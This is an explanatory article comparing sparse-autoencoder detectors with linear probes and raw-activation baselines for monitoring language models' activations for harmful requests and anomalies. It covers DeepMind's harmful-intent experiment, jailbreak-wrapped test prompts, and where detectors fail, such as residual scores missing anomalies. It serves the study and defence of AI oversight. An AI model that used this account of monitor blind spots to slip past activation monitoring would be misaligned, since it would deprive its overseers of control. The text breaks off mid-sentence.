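# Sparse autoencoder anomaly detectors compared with linear probes and raw-activation baselines

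## The detectors and the question that divides them

Activation monitoring detects misuse or odd behaviour in a language model by examining its activations, the numbers it computes internally, instead of its input or output text. A small program called a detector turns the activations into a score and raises an alarm if the score is high enough. Some detectors use the activations directly. Others first pass them through a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that re-expresses them as a short list of active features, many of which people can name. Researchers disagree about whether the SAE improves detection or only makes alarms easier to explain, and the answer depends a good deal on the detector's training data.

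A monitor for a chat model should flag a harmful request placed inside a role-play script that is meant to stop the model from refusing. It should not flag a message that quotes the same request and asks only how many words it contains. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team collected prompts of both kinds for an experiment they published in March 2025. They labelled the first kind "harmful" even when the script worked and the model no longer refused, so a detector could not succeed just by predicting refusals.

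*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) notes that using a second language model to judge every conversation could double the cost of running the service. A small detector adds very little cost because it uses activations the monitored model has already computed. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports that, on one consumer graphics card, a separate safety classifier takes 50 to 90 milliseconds, while a detector that shares the monitored model's computation takes 4. Google DeepMind already runs detectors of this type in public versions of Gemini.

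### Raw activations and sparse features

A transformer, the architecture behind current chat models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each token. Each layer computes an update from these vectors and adds it to them before the next layer runs. This running vector is called the residual stream. In Llama 3 8B, a mid-sized open model, it holds 4,096 numbers per token. "Raw activations" below means this vector at a chosen layer, unmodified.

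A linear probe is about the simplest detector that can be applied to a model's activations. It multiplies each of the 4,096 activation values by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. It learns the weights from examples that people have labelled harmful or harmless. Training in effect looks for one direction in a 4,096-dimensional space along which harmful prompts lie further out than harmless ones. The probe is "dense" because every value gets a weight.

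It is hard to tell why a dense probe fired because numbers in the residual stream rarely mean much on their own. The usual explanation is superposition. Models seem to represent more concepts than they have dimensions, storing each concept as a direction that overlaps slightly with others.

An SAE is meant to undo the overlap. Its encoder computes a much longer list from the 4,096 numbers and sets every negative result to zero. Its decoder then computes an approximation of the original vector from the list. Training minimises the sum of the approximation's squared error and a sparsity penalty that grows with the total size of the entries. Without the penalty, the network could copy the activation across, because the list is long enough to hold it. The penalty pushes the network to represent each activation with only a few entries. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*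 (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) trained SAEs with 16,384-entry lists on six chat models, and in some of them only about 100 entries were active on a typical input.

Each entry in the list is a latent. Nobody specifies in advance what a latent should stand for, so researchers work it out later from the text on which it is active. Latents can be very narrow. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes one that is strongly active on the English phrase "living room" but inactive on its French translation. The reconstruction is also imperfect, and the part of each activation that the latents miss is called the reconstruction residual.

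The encoder is a fixed function of the raw activation, so it can lose information but cannot add any. If sparse features improve detection, they must do so by making the relevant pattern easier to find with limited data or a simple scoring rule. Smith and colleagues, for example, expected a classifier restricted to a few latents to be less likely to fit accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples.

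### With labels and without

"Detection" here refers to two tasks that people often confuse. In supervised detection, engineers have labelled examples of what they want to detect and train the detector to separate them from normal data. In one-class detection, they have only normal data, and the detector scores how atypical a new input is. The table groups the main detectors by task and by what they take as input.

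| | Raw activations | SAE latents |
|---|---|---|
| **Labelled bad examples** | Dense linear probe | *k*-sparse probe |
| **Normal data alone** | Mahalanobis distance, Gaussian mixture model | FREQMASK-KM, count of never-seen latents |

A *k*-sparse probe is a linear classifier on only *k* latents, typically the ones whose average activation differs most between the two classes. Kantamneni and colleagues mostly use *k* = 16 or 128. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an activation lies from the mean of the normal data, in units of that data's spread in each direction. A Gaussian mixture model describes the normal data as a combination of several Gaussian distributions and treats low-likelihood points as anomalous. FREQMASK-KM, which Chen and colleagues introduced, groups the normal data into clusters with similar latent patterns and measures the distance from a new input to the nearest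 cluster centre, using only the most frequently active latents. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) uses a cruder score, the number of latents active on the new input that were never active in the trusted data.

The argument for doing without labels is that attackers invent new disguises, and a labelled set contains only those already collected. But a one-class detector can mistakenly flag inputs that are unusual but harmless. For example, a detector fitted on coding and arithmetic might flag its first question about veterinary surgery. It has no direct way to distinguish this benign novelty from dangerous inputs.

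Some experiments don't fit into a single row of the table. Johnston and colleagues also tried detectors that use both trusted data and unlabelled test data, which may contain anomalies. They compare this to a team that collects anomalies as they turn up and gradually improves its detector. Detectors that use only trusted data have the harder task of catching the behaviour the first time it occurs. The supervised "linear probe" that Chen and colleagues use as their reference reads SAE features, so it belongs in the right-hand column, although its name would lead most readers to look for it on the left.

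There is reason to expect sparse features to matter more without labels. With labels, training can find a useful direction in the raw activations even if each number means little. Without labels, nothing in the data marks harm as more important than topic, length or style, so which inputs look unusual depends heavily on the choice of coordinates. Results for SAEs with labels, good or bad, are therefore weak evidence about SAEs without them.

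### Two meanings of "out-of-distribution"

The two literatures use "out-of-distribution" to mean different things. For a trained classifier, it normally describes the test set. Smith and colleagues trained their probes on prompts with four kinds of jailbreak (a disguise meant to get past a model's refusals), including a role-play script and a string of machine-optimised nonsense characters, and tested them on two kinds they had held back. They also changed the harmless prompts. The training set included requests to count the words of a harmful text, while the test set had requests to repeat such a text in capitals or find synonyms for its key words. The harmful and harmless test prompts therefore both differed from the training data, and the probe had to tell them apart. Kramár and colleagues study a more ordinary shift, from short inputs to very long ones, and report that existing probes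 perform poorly under it.

One-class detectors are meant to flag out-of-distribution inputs. Chen and colleagues describe their approach as modelling safe data and flagging whatever falls outside it. In the Google DeepMind test, by contrast, a good probe had to be unaffected by novelty.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) uses models that answer correctly when the prompt names Alice and follow a faulty rule when it names Bob. The detector learns only from Alice's easy questions and is then tested on whether it can distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones. All the test questions are harder than the training questions, but the detector should flag only Bob's.

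In the Google DeepMind result, probes on SAE latents did worse than a dense probe on a shifted test set, the held-back jailbreaks. Those probes were classifiers trained with labels, so the result does not show how well sparse features serve a detector that has only normal data.

### Measuring a detector

Most of the studies report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad example scores above a randomly chosen normal one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.0. The other common metric is the true-positive rate at a 5% false-positive rate (TPR at 5% FPR), the share of bad examples caught when the threshold is set to flag 5% of normal ones.

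Suppose a test set has 20 harmless prompts and 4 harmful ones. Detector A gives three of the harmless prompts scores of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70, and the other seventeen score below 0.50. The harmful prompts score 0.95, 0.75, 0.65 and 0.60. There are 4 × 20 = 80 ways to pair a harmful prompt with a harmless one. The harmful prompt at 0.95 scores higher than all 20 harmless prompts, the one at 0.75 scores higher than 18, and the other two score higher than 17 each. The harmful prompt therefore scores higher in 72 of the 80 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.90. A 5% false positive rate allows one false alarm among the 20 harmless prompts, so the threshold goes just above 0.80, and only the harmless prompt at 0.90 is flagged. One of the four harmful prompts scores above this threshold, so the TPR is 25%.

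Detector B scores three of the harmful prompts above all the harmless ones, but the fourth scores above only 12 harmless ones. Its wins are 60 + 12 = 72, so its AUROC is also 0.90. Its TPR at 5% FPR is 75%.

In practice, AUROC can be a poor guide to how many unsafe cases a detector catches at a low false-positive rate. On Qwen3 8B, another open chat model, Chen and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.915 and 0.917 for two detectors built on SAE features, but at a 5% false-positive rate one caught 42.9% of the unsafe cases and the other 58.1%. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* reports a starker case with ShieldGemma, a public safety classifier. Tested against harmless prompts that look harmful, ShieldGemma had an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.86, but it caught only 15% to 31% of the harmful prompts at a 1% false-positive rate.

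Even a 5% false-positive rate is high for a system that blocks users, because a service with a million harmless requests a day would produce 50,000 false alarms. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a system at Anthropic that uses a linear probe as its first stage and flags 0.05% of production traffic overall, a hundredth of that 5%. A first stage can flag much more traffic if it only passes suspicious exchanges to a slower, better classifier. An earlier version of the Anthropic system sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage.

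Both measures also leave out the difficulty of choosing a threshold in advance. Chen and colleagues choose theirs using the evaluation data, which no operator can do, so it hits 5% exactly. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that a probe's threshold from one dataset does not carry over to another, and that on an independent set of prompts the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sound harmful. Kramár and colleagues guard against this by setting thresholds on data from a different distribution than their test data.

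### What a fair comparison needs

To isolate the effect of the sparse features, an experimenter should have both detectors read the same layer and tokens, train them on the same labeled examples, and tune them equally. Kantamneni and colleagues take most of these precautions. Their main probes all read the last token of the prompt at one layer. They try ten settings for each probing method, and in their standard comparison they choose the best performer on validation data before looking at the test score.

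SAE probes can look better than they are when the baselines have less of the prompt to work with. When both used only the last token, SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. That share rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes could use each latent's highest value across the whole prompt while the baselines still used only the last token. It fell to 8.7% once the baselines also had a sensible way to use the whole prompt, so more than half of the SAE probes' apparent success was due to weak baselines.

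Tuning can make a one-class detector depend on labels. Chen and colleagues fit their one-class detectors on safe data, but they choose settings such as the number of clusters by AUROC, which requires unsafe examples. They tune the raw-activation detectors the same way, so this probably distorts the absolute figures more than the difference between raw and sparse detectors.

The SAE must also suit the model, a requirement that raw-activation detectors don't have. Johnston and colleagues applied SAEs trained on the original models to fine-tuned versions, which may have put the sparse features at a disadvantage. Smith and colleagues had the same concern, so they fine-tuned their SAEs on chat data before the final comparison. They acknowledge, though, that their data cleaning favored the dense probe, because they had used SAE latents to find and remove accidental formatting differences between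 the harmful and harmless prompts before training it.

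## How each detector turns an activation into a score

In the formulas below, **a** is the activation vector and *s* is the detector's score, where a higher score means a more suspicious input. Some scores depend heavily on the coordinates used to describe **a**, while others don't depend on them at all. This matters because an SAE contributes a new set of coordinates.

### Scores on raw activations

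A dense linear probe computes

*s* = **w** · **a** + *b*

where **w** holds one weight per activation value and *b* is a constant. The usual fitting method is logistic regression. It converts *s* into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)), and adjusts the weights until labelled bad examples get probabilities near 1 and normal examples get probabilities near 0. A probe with 4,096 weights can usually fit 1,000 examples perfectly in many different ways, so Kantamneni and colleagues add a penalty on the squared size of the weights (L2 regularisation), which favours a solution with small ones.

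A prompt has many tokens, so the probe also needs a rule for choosing or combining them. Probing only the last token relies on the model having gathered the relevant information there. Smith and colleagues found that the marker that ends the user's turn was about as good a place to probe as any, and they suspect the model collects evidence of harmful content at that token. The attention-pooled probe that Kantamneni and colleagues built learns where to look. It computes

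*s* = Σₜ αₜ (**a**ₜ · **v**)

where **a**ₜ is the activation at token *t* and **v** plays the part of the ordinary probe weights. The αₜ are positive, sum to 1 and grow with **a**ₜ · **q**, where **q** is a second learned vector. A few relevant tokens can then dominate the score of a long prompt.

Without labels, a detector needs some definition of "unusual", and plain distance from the mean of the normal data is a poor one because it ignores how much the data varies in each direction. Suppose activations had only two coordinates, and the normal data were Gaussian with mean zero and a standard deviation of 10 on the first axis and 0.2 on the second. A new input with the activation (3, 1) is five standard deviations from the mean on the second axis. Its Euclidean distance from the mean is only √(3² + 1²) = 3.16, and about three quarters of normal points are further away than that. The Mahalanobis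 distance divides each deviation by the standard deviation in its direction, which gives √((3/10)² + (1/0.2)²) = 5.01. Only about one normal point in 280,000 has a Mahalanobis distance that large.

The general formula is

*s* = √((**a** − **μ**)ᵀ *C*⁻¹ (**a** − **μ**))

where **μ** is the mean of the normal data and *C* its covariance matrix, which records the spread of each coordinate and how each pair of coordinates varies together. The pairs matter. Rotate the two axes by 45 degrees and the normal data becomes a thin diagonal strip. Each coordinate now has a standard deviation of 7.07, and the test point becomes (1.41, 2.83). Dividing each coordinate by its own standard deviation gives a distance of only 0.45, which looks perfectly normal. The full formula still gives 5.01, because *C* records that the two coordinates almost always move together. In fact no invertible linear change of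 coordinates affects it. If an SAE were only a linear change of coordinates that kept all the information, it could do nothing for the full Mahalanobis distance.

The drawback is the size of *C*, which has 8.4 million distinct entries at width 4,096. With fewer normal examples than dimensions, *C* has no inverse, so Chen and colleagues add a small constant to its diagonal to make it invertible. Johnston and colleagues also try a version that measures distance only along the directions in which normal data varies most. That version would miss the anomaly in the example because it would drop the second axis and keep only the 3/10 from the first.

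A single mean is also a bad summary when normal data forms separate groups. If half the normal points sit near −10 on some axis and half near +10, a point at 0 is exactly at the mean, though no normal input looks like it. A Gaussian mixture model gives each group its own Gaussian and computes

*s* = −log Σₖ πₖ *N*(**a**; **μ**ₖ, *C*ₖ)

where πₖ is the share of normal data in group *k* and *N* is the Gaussian density with that group's mean and covariance. Chen and colleagues use between 10 and 100 groups, depending on the model. They keep only the diagonal of each *C*ₖ, so a single group can't represent a slanted strip, although a row of small groups can roughly cover one. Johnston and colleagues use the name "Gaussian mixture model" for something else: they fit one Gaussian to trusted data and one to unlabelled test data, then repeatedly reassign the test points between the two and refit.

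The one-class support vector machine (SVM) draws a boundary around the normal data instead of estimating its density. With the standard similarity function, its score is

*s* = ρ − Σᵢ αᵢ exp(−γ‖**a** − **a**ᵢ‖²)

The **a**ᵢ are normal examples that the method stores, each with a weight αᵢ. The constant γ controls how fast similarity fades with distance, and ρ sets the boundary at *s* = 0. An input far from every stored example gets a similarity near zero, so its score is high. The setting ν limits the share of normal data that may fall outside the boundary. Because the score uses Euclidean distance, Chen and colleagues first rescale each coordinate to the same spread. In the two-axis example, rescaling turns (3, 1) into (0.3, 5) and exposes the anomaly, but it would fail on the rotated version.

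Johnston and colleagues also use the local outlier factor, which compares the density of data around a new point with the density around its nearest neighbours. Chen and colleagues include Deep SVDD and CVDD. Both train a small neural network to map normal activations close to one centre (Deep SVDD) or several (CVDD), then score an input by its distance from the nearest centre.

A normalising flow is a more elaborate density model. It is a neural network trained as an invertible map, **u** = *f*(**a**), that turns the complicated distribution of activations into a simple one. EleutherAI, the research group to which Johnston belongs, used a simple distribution with independent coordinates, each Laplace-distributed (a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian) with variance 1. In a blog post, the group describes scoring an activation by how improbable **u** is under this distribution,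 which amounts to adding up the absolute values of its coordinates. A full likelihood would also include a term for how much *f* stretches or squeezes space around **a**. As an alternative, EleutherAI computed the Mahalanobis distance on **u**, with the mean and covariance re-estimated from the trusted data. The two scores can differ a lot if the monitored model differs from the one used to train the flow. EleutherAI trained its flows on the base version of Llama 3.1, but the models it tested had been trained further.

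If unlabelled test data is available, a detector can look for directions in which that data varies more than trusted data does. The score that Johnston and colleagues call quantum entropy first rescales activation space so that trusted data has equal spread in every direction. Any direction in which the rescaled test data spreads widely is suspicious. The score combines the ordinary Mahalanobis distance with the distance along the most suspicious direction.

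### Scores on sparse latents

All the sparse detectors start by running the SAE's encoder,

**z** = ReLU(*W*ₑ**a** + **b**ₑ)

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and **z** is the list of latent activations. The decoder then computes the reconstruction **â** = *W*_d**z** + **b**_d. Two common variants change the way small values drop out. A JumpReLU SAE sets a latent to zero unless it passes a learned threshold, and otherwise leaves its value alone. A top-*k* SAE keeps only a fixed number of the largest latents. Kantamneni and colleagues used published SAEs of both kinds, and Johnston and colleagues used top-*k* ones.

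A *k*-sparse probe computes *s* = Σⱼ *v*ⱼ*z*ⱼ + *b* over its *k* chosen latents. One way to choose them is by the difference in mean activation between the two classes, but this scores each latent separately, so it can pick several that carry the same information. Another is to fit a logistic regression on all the latents with L1 regularisation, a penalty on the absolute size of the weights that drives most of them to exactly zero. *A is for Absorption* (2024), a study of flaws in SAE latents, takes the *k* latents with the largest weights in such a fit. Smith and colleagues instead adjust the penalty until about *k* latents have nonzero weights, then refit the weights on those latents with no penalty. They found little difference between this method and choosing by mean difference.

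Smith and colleagues also trained ordinary linear probes on the reconstruction **â** to test whether the SAE had preserved the relevant information, since a probe on **â** can use only what the encoder kept. They did not expect these probes to be useful as practical detectors.

An SAE probe can summarize a prompt by taking each latent's maximum over all the tokens. The maximum of a latent for explosives, for example, shows whether the topic came up strongly anywhere in the prompt. Taking the maximum of a raw coordinate means little, because each one mixes many concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues found that max-pooling raw activations works poorly, so it makes a weak baseline for a pooled SAE probe.

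Among the scores that need only normal data, the diagonal Mahalanobis distance treats the latents as independent:

*s* = √(Σⱼ (*z*ⱼ − μⱼ)² / σⱼ²)

where μⱼ and σⱼ are the mean and standard deviation of latent *j* on normal data. A full covariance matrix for 16,384 latents would have 134 million distinct entries, far too many to estimate from typical datasets. The formula breaks down for a latent that is never active on normal data, because its standard deviation is zero. An implementation has to set some minimum, and the choice can matter a lot, since one such latent may then dominate the sum.

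The count of never-seen latents uses only the latents that cause this problem. It ignores how strongly they activate, and it depends on the size of the normal dataset because more normal data leaves fewer latents unseen.

For detectors that cluster the normal data, the score is the distance to the nearest cluster centre, *s* = min_c ‖**z** − **μ**_c‖. FREQMASK-KM computes this distance using only the most frequently active latents.

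Another score is the length of the reconstruction residual, *s* = ‖**a** − **â**‖. (Chen and colleagues also use a variant in which the SAE adapts to each cluster.) A large residual may mean that the input contains something for which the dictionary has no latent, but SAEs leave a residual on ordinary inputs too. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) splits the residual into absent features, linear error and nonlinear error. Only the absent features correspond to missing latents, so the other two parts are background noise for an anomaly detector.

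In the two-axis example, what an SAE can detect depends heavily on its dictionary. Suppose the SAE has two latents, one for each direction along the first axis, and none for the second axis. It reconstructs (3, 1) as (3, 0), which leaves a residual of length 1. The latent activations look normal, so the anomaly shows up only in the residual.

Suppose the dictionary also has a latent for the positive direction of the second axis, with a JumpReLU threshold of 0.8. That threshold is four standard deviations above the mean, so the latent is active on about one normal point in 30,000 and would probably never be active in a normal dataset of a few thousand points. On the test point it is active with a value of 1, which raises the count of never-seen latents from 0 to 1. The reconstruction is now exact, so the residual falls to zero. A detector based on the residual would therefore miss the anomaly,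 although it would catch it with the smaller dictionary.

The table compares each of the test point's scores with the 95th percentile of that score among normal points, assuming Gaussian data and, for the distance to a centre, a single centre at the mean.

| Score | Test point (3, 1) | 95% of normal points score at or below |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 3.16 | 19.6 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 5.01 | 2.45 |
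| Diagonal Mahalanobis distance, axes rotated by 45° | 0.45 | 2.77 |
| Residual, no latent for the second axis | 1.0 | 0.39 |
| Never-seen latents, with a latent for the second axis | 1 | 0 |
| Distance to centre, with a latent for the second axis | 4.2 | 16.1 |

In the last row, the new latent is active but hardly changes the distance because the latents for the first axis vary much more, so having the right latent doesn't help under this scoring rule.

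### What the sparse basis can add

Any score computed from the latents is also a score computed from the raw activation, just with the encoder as its first step. The best possible detector on raw activations is therefore at least as good as the best possible detector on latents. (Information theorists know this as the data-processing inequality.)

But nobody has the best possible detector, and with limited data the sparse basis could reduce the number of examples needed. Suppose harm depends on only 16 of 16,384 latents. In standard learning theory, the number of examples needed to find a sparse classifier grows roughly as the number of relevant latents times the natural logarithm of the total number, here 16 × 9.7, or about 155. For an unrestricted linear classifier on raw activations, it grows in proportion to the number of coordinates, here 4,096. These figures leave out constants, and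 a regularised dense probe can need far fewer examples when the two classes are well separated, so they show only why an advantage is plausible.

Chen and colleagues prove that, for their one-class detector, the amount of normal data needed to identify the most frequently active latents grows logarithmically with the dictionary's size. The proof takes the SAE as given, and they note that it does not establish whether unsafe inputs look different from safe ones in the resulting space.

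All this assumes that a few latents capture the concept. Looking back on their experiment, Smith and colleagues distinguish three kinds of pattern that a probe can pick up: noise specific to the training examples, spurious correlations that hold only in the original distribution, and the true signal. More data removes the noise. Sparsity helps with the spurious correlations only if the true signal is easier to express in a few latents than they are, which is not guaranteed. A formatting quirk may well have a cleaner latent than harmful intent does, in which case choosing latents by mean difference would select the quirk.

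An SAE's coordinates can also be wrong for the data. The Kempner Institute's *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* argues that each type of SAE has built-in assumptions about how concepts are arranged. Some concepts can't be separated by a flat boundary, and some take up more dimensions than others. An SAE whose assumptions conflict with these properties systematically fails to recover the concepts that have them.

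A 1-sparse probe uses a single SAE latent. At least with ReLU and JumpReLU encoders, that latent exceeds a given level exactly when a weighted sum of the raw activations does, so the probe is a linear probe whose weights came from the SAE's training and not from the labels. The single-latent case therefore supports a stronger argument against SAE probes, that they are merely restricted linear probes. The reasoning is that latents are almost linear functions of the activation, so a probe on latents can learn only a subset of what a dense probe can, and starts at a disadvantage.

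Two SAE latents can separate requests that a linear probe cannot. For example, a model might store two concepts in opposite directions along one axis, as superposition allows, so that the activation *a* along that axis is +3 for requests about weapons, −3 for requests about poisons, and near 0 for harmless requests. A linear probe computes *wa* + *b*, so its score at 0 is the average of its scores at +3 and −3. At least one kind of harmful request must therefore score no higher than a harmless request at 0. An SAE with the latents ReLU(*a* − 1) and ReLU(−*a* − 1) avoids this problem because the sum of the two latents is 2 for both kinds of harmful request and 0 for harmless ones.

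A probe on ReLU latents is linear in the raw activation only across inputs with the same set of active latents, because its effective weights change whenever that set changes. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) argues that when a model stores concepts as directions in superposition, a linear probe may be unable to read them out, because recovering them takes a nonlinear step.

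*Stop Probing, Start Coding* doesn't conclude that SAEs solve the problem. The classical way to recover sparse concepts is to run an optimisation for each input. An SAE replaces this with one fixed encoder, which is faster but less accurate. The paper's abstract names this as the largest source of error, while the ICML version attributes the error to learned dictionaries whose directions are substantially wrong. On either account, the encoder's nonlinearity makes an SAE probe more flexible than the "restricted linear probe" argument implies, but current SAEs may waste that flexibility.

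A nonlinear classifier on raw activations could also separate the weapons and poisons from the harmless requests, so the example supports nonlinear detectors in general, not just sparse autoencoders. Kantamneni and colleagues account for this by including nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network among their raw-activation baselines.

### Anomalies missing from the SAE's training data

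One objection to using SAEs for anomaly detection, raised in online discussions, is that an SAE learns its dictionary from data. It can therefore have a latent for an anomaly only if the training data contained something similar, in which case the anomaly was not really new.

In the two-axis example, leaving out the second axis adds only 0.04 to the mean squared error on normal data, while leaving out the first adds 100. If the autoencoder were trained only on normal data, a latent for the second axis would barely reduce the error, and the sparsity penalty would discourage learning one.

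If the dictionary lacks a crucial feature, the residual may still reveal the anomaly, because the SAE should reconstruct the input unusually badly, as it does with (3, 1). But an ordinary autoencoder, which compresses the activation through a narrow middle layer, also reconstructs unfamiliar inputs badly, so it is unclear why the detector needs a sparse one. The residual uses the latents only to compute the reconstruction, so their sparsity and readability may be irrelevant. In the example, an ordinary autoencoder with one middle unit, aligned with the first axis, leaves the same residual of 1.

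An ordinary autoencoder discards whatever lies outside a low-dimensional surface, while an SAE discards whatever a small number of its latents can't express. An activation made of many familiar directions, each only faintly present, may lie entirely within the surface. The ordinary autoencoder then reconstructs it well, but the SAE loses the faint components because they fall below its thresholds. Whether this helps the SAE detect anomalies depends on whether real anomalies also combine many faint directions. The SAE's residual should therefore be shown to outperform an ordinary autoencoder's before anyone claims an advantage for it.

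There are two other ways to avoid the objection. An anomaly may combine familiar latents in an unfamiliar way, which a score computed from latents jointly could detect without any new latent. Or the SAE can be trained on broader data than the detector. Johnston and colleagues do this by taking SAEs from the base model, then using a much narrower set of trusted examples to define which latents count as normal. Chen and colleagues instead train their SAEs on the same safe data that defines normal behaviour. Counting never-seen latents would make little sense there, because a latent that never activates during training gets no signal to shape its direction.

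### Cost per token

Almost all of a detector's computation at run time is multiplication. The table gives the approximate number of multiplications per token for an activation with 4,096 values and a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 latents.

| Detector | Multiplications per token |
|---|---|
| Dense linear probe | 4 thousand |
| *k*-sparse probe, *k* = 16 | 66 thousand |
| Gaussian mixture, 10 diagonal groups | 82 thousand |
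| Mahalanobis distance, full covariance | 17 million |
| SAE encoder, all latents | 67 million |

The encoder multiplies each of the 4,096 values by a separate weight for each of the 16,384 latents, which requires 67 million multiplications. Computing the residual requires only about 0.4 million more when 100 latents are active, because the decoder uses only the active latents.

A *k*-sparse probe can avoid nearly all of this. In a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE, each latent depends only on its own row of weights, so an engineer can keep the 16 rows that the probe uses and delete the rest. This does not work for a top-*k* SAE, because whether a latent stays active depends on all the others. It also does not work for a count of never-seen latents, which requires checking every latent that was inactive on normal data.

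The one-class SVM can take as much computation as the full encoder. The setting ν is also a lower bound on the share of normal examples it must store. With ν = 0.1 and 165,000 normal examples, roughly the number Chen and colleagues use for fitting, it stores at least 16,500. Comparing a new activation with all of these takes about 67 million multiplications.

These detectors all need little computation compared with the monitored model. A model with 8 billion parameters performs roughly 8 billion multiplications per token, so the full encoder adds less than 1% and the Mahalanobis distance about 0.2%. But Kantamneni and colleagues include much larger SAEs, with about a million latents. At width 4,096, an encoder that large would need about 4 billion multiplications per token, half as many as the model itself.

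The compute needed per conversation also depends on how many tokens the detector processes. Chen and colleagues score only the final token of the model's response, so they run the encoder once per exchange. A detector that takes the maximum of each latent over a 1,000-token prompt runs the encoder 1,000 times.

Chen and colleagues report that they trained each SAE in under five minutes on a single older graphics card, with the activations already saved, while fitting the Mahalanobis, Gaussian mixture or SVM detectors took 5 to 20 minutes. The SAEs were trained on only about 206,000 activations, one per response.

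## Google DeepMind's test on harmful intent

Smith and colleagues' team had invested heavily in SAEs but had no good way to tell how well they worked, because nobody has a list of the concepts a language model really uses to compare with an SAE's latents. The team settled for testing SAEs indirectly, on an ordinary task that an engineer could describe without mentioning interpretability. It reasoned that SAEs should already help with such a task if they will one day help with something as hard as detecting deception.

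The Google DeepMind team considered detecting harmful requests a suitable test for SAEs because success is measurable, people outside interpretability research care about the task, and the team thought SAEs might have an advantage. Ideally the SAE probes would beat the dense probe, but coming close would also have counted in their favour if they worked in a noticeably different way. The results appeared in March 2025 in a blog post, *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, which collected findings that the team didn't think suited a paper.

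### Why the team expected sparse probes to generalise better

The team based the prediction on an assumption that harmful intent is a fairly simple logical combination of a few basic concepts. Some, such as danger or violence, would be part of the harm. Others, such as phrasing typical of jailbreaks or of people who mean harm, would only tend to accompany it. A good SAE would have a latent, or a small cluster of latents, for each concept. A probe restricted to a few latents would have to use the most important ones, and those should still work on new kinds of prompt. A dense probe can spread small weights over thousands of values, so it has many more ways to fit accidental differences between the harmful and harmless training examples.

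The team's theory predicted that sparse probes would outperform dense probes only when the test prompts differed from the training prompts. The team expected no advantage on familiar prompts, because every weight of a dense probe is trained using labels, while an SAE is trained without them.

### The prompts and the probes

The team monitored Gemma 2 9B IT, the chat version of an open Google model with 9 billion parameters. The probes used the residual stream at layer 20, where the team got its most reliable results. The harmful training requests came from HarmBench, a public benchmark of requests that a chat model should refuse, and the harmless ones came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions.

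A probe could probably separate those two collections by topic alone, so the team added hard cases to both. It wrapped some harmful requests in jailbreaks and turned others into harmless ones by asking the model to do something trivial with the text.

| | Training and validation | Shifted test |
|---|---|---|
| **Sources of prompts** | HarmBench, Alpaca | AdvBench (harmful requests), an over-refusal benchmark, an internal chat dataset |
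| **Jailbreaks** | Three role-play scripts and one machine-optimised string | Two other jailbreak prompts |
| **Harmless rewordings** | Count the words in the text; ignore the one numbered instruction that contains it | Repeat the text in capitals; list synonyms for its key words |
| **Examples** | 4,046 for training, 1,014 for validation | 3,850 |

The over-refusal benchmark contains harmless requests that sound toxic and that chat models often refuse by mistake. When it had a choice, the team also put the weaker jailbreaks in the training set to make the shift harder. It removed formatting differences between HarmBench and Alpaca, which it had found by inspecting SAE latents.

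The team scored each prompt by either taking the maximum over all tokens, which generally worked best, or using the token that marks the end of the user's turn, which worked about as well. The choice of token therefore probably didn't determine which kind of probe performed best.

### Dense and sparse probes under shift

The dense probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and about 0.999 on the shifted test. On the shifted test, a harmful prompt scored below a harmless one in only about one pair in a thousand, even though both came from sources not used in the probe's training. This surprised the team almost as much as the SAEs' failure did, because its members had thought harmful intent was complicated to detect.

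Single latents did much worse and could not fit even the training set. After the team trained its SAEs further on chat data, the best single latent improved a lot and in some cases came close to the dense probe, but never matched it.

The team then tried between 2 and 50 latents. In their summary, Smith and colleagues say that about 20 are needed to fit the training set. In their detailed results, they report that 5 or more largely close the gap to the dense probe, although a small gap generally remains. The two statements are compatible if fitting the training set is the stricter standard, but reading only one of them gives the wrong idea of how compactly the latents represent harmful intent.

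With enough latents, the sparse probes were near perfect on new prompts of the kind seen in training but clearly worse on the shifted ones, while the dense probe's performance barely changed between the two sets. The team had predicted the opposite. Choosing the latents by a different method gave similar results, so a crude selection rule is unlikely to explain the sparse probes' drop.

### Further training on chat data

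One possible reason was that the team had used the wrong SAEs. It had started with Gemma Scope, its own published collection. The Gemma Scope SAEs for the chat model had been trained on the model's activations on pretraining text formatted as user prompts, rather than on real conversations that included the model's replies. They might therefore have lacked latents for concepts that matter mainly in chat.

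The team tried training new SAEs on chat data and fine-tuning the existing ones on it. Both helped about equally, so the team used fine-tuning, which takes less compute, for the main results. The team estimated that fine-tuning closed about half the gap between the SAE probes and the dense probe.

Further variations made no clear difference. The team started the fine-tuning from an earlier point in the SAE's training and randomly reset some of the latents so that they could learn chat concepts. It also added the probe's training prompts to the SAE's training data, which should have given the SAE an unusually good chance of learning whatever distinguishes them. Smith and colleagues found it curious that so little made a difference and suspect that the experiment was too noisy to reveal small effects.

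SAEs with reset latents could support better probes than the original chat SAEs while having less readable latents. The team measured readability by having a language model write an explanation of each latent and then use the explanation to predict where the latent is active. The team suggests that readability fell because the new chat latents had less training than the old ones they replaced, which had raised the average score without being useful for this task. Even so, the result shows that readability and detection performance can't be used as stand-ins for each other.

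### Probes on the SAE's reconstruction

The team's linear probes on the reconstruction **â** help to tell whether the sparse probes failed because the SAE lost the relevant information or because a few latents can't express it. The decoder is linear, so such a probe computes

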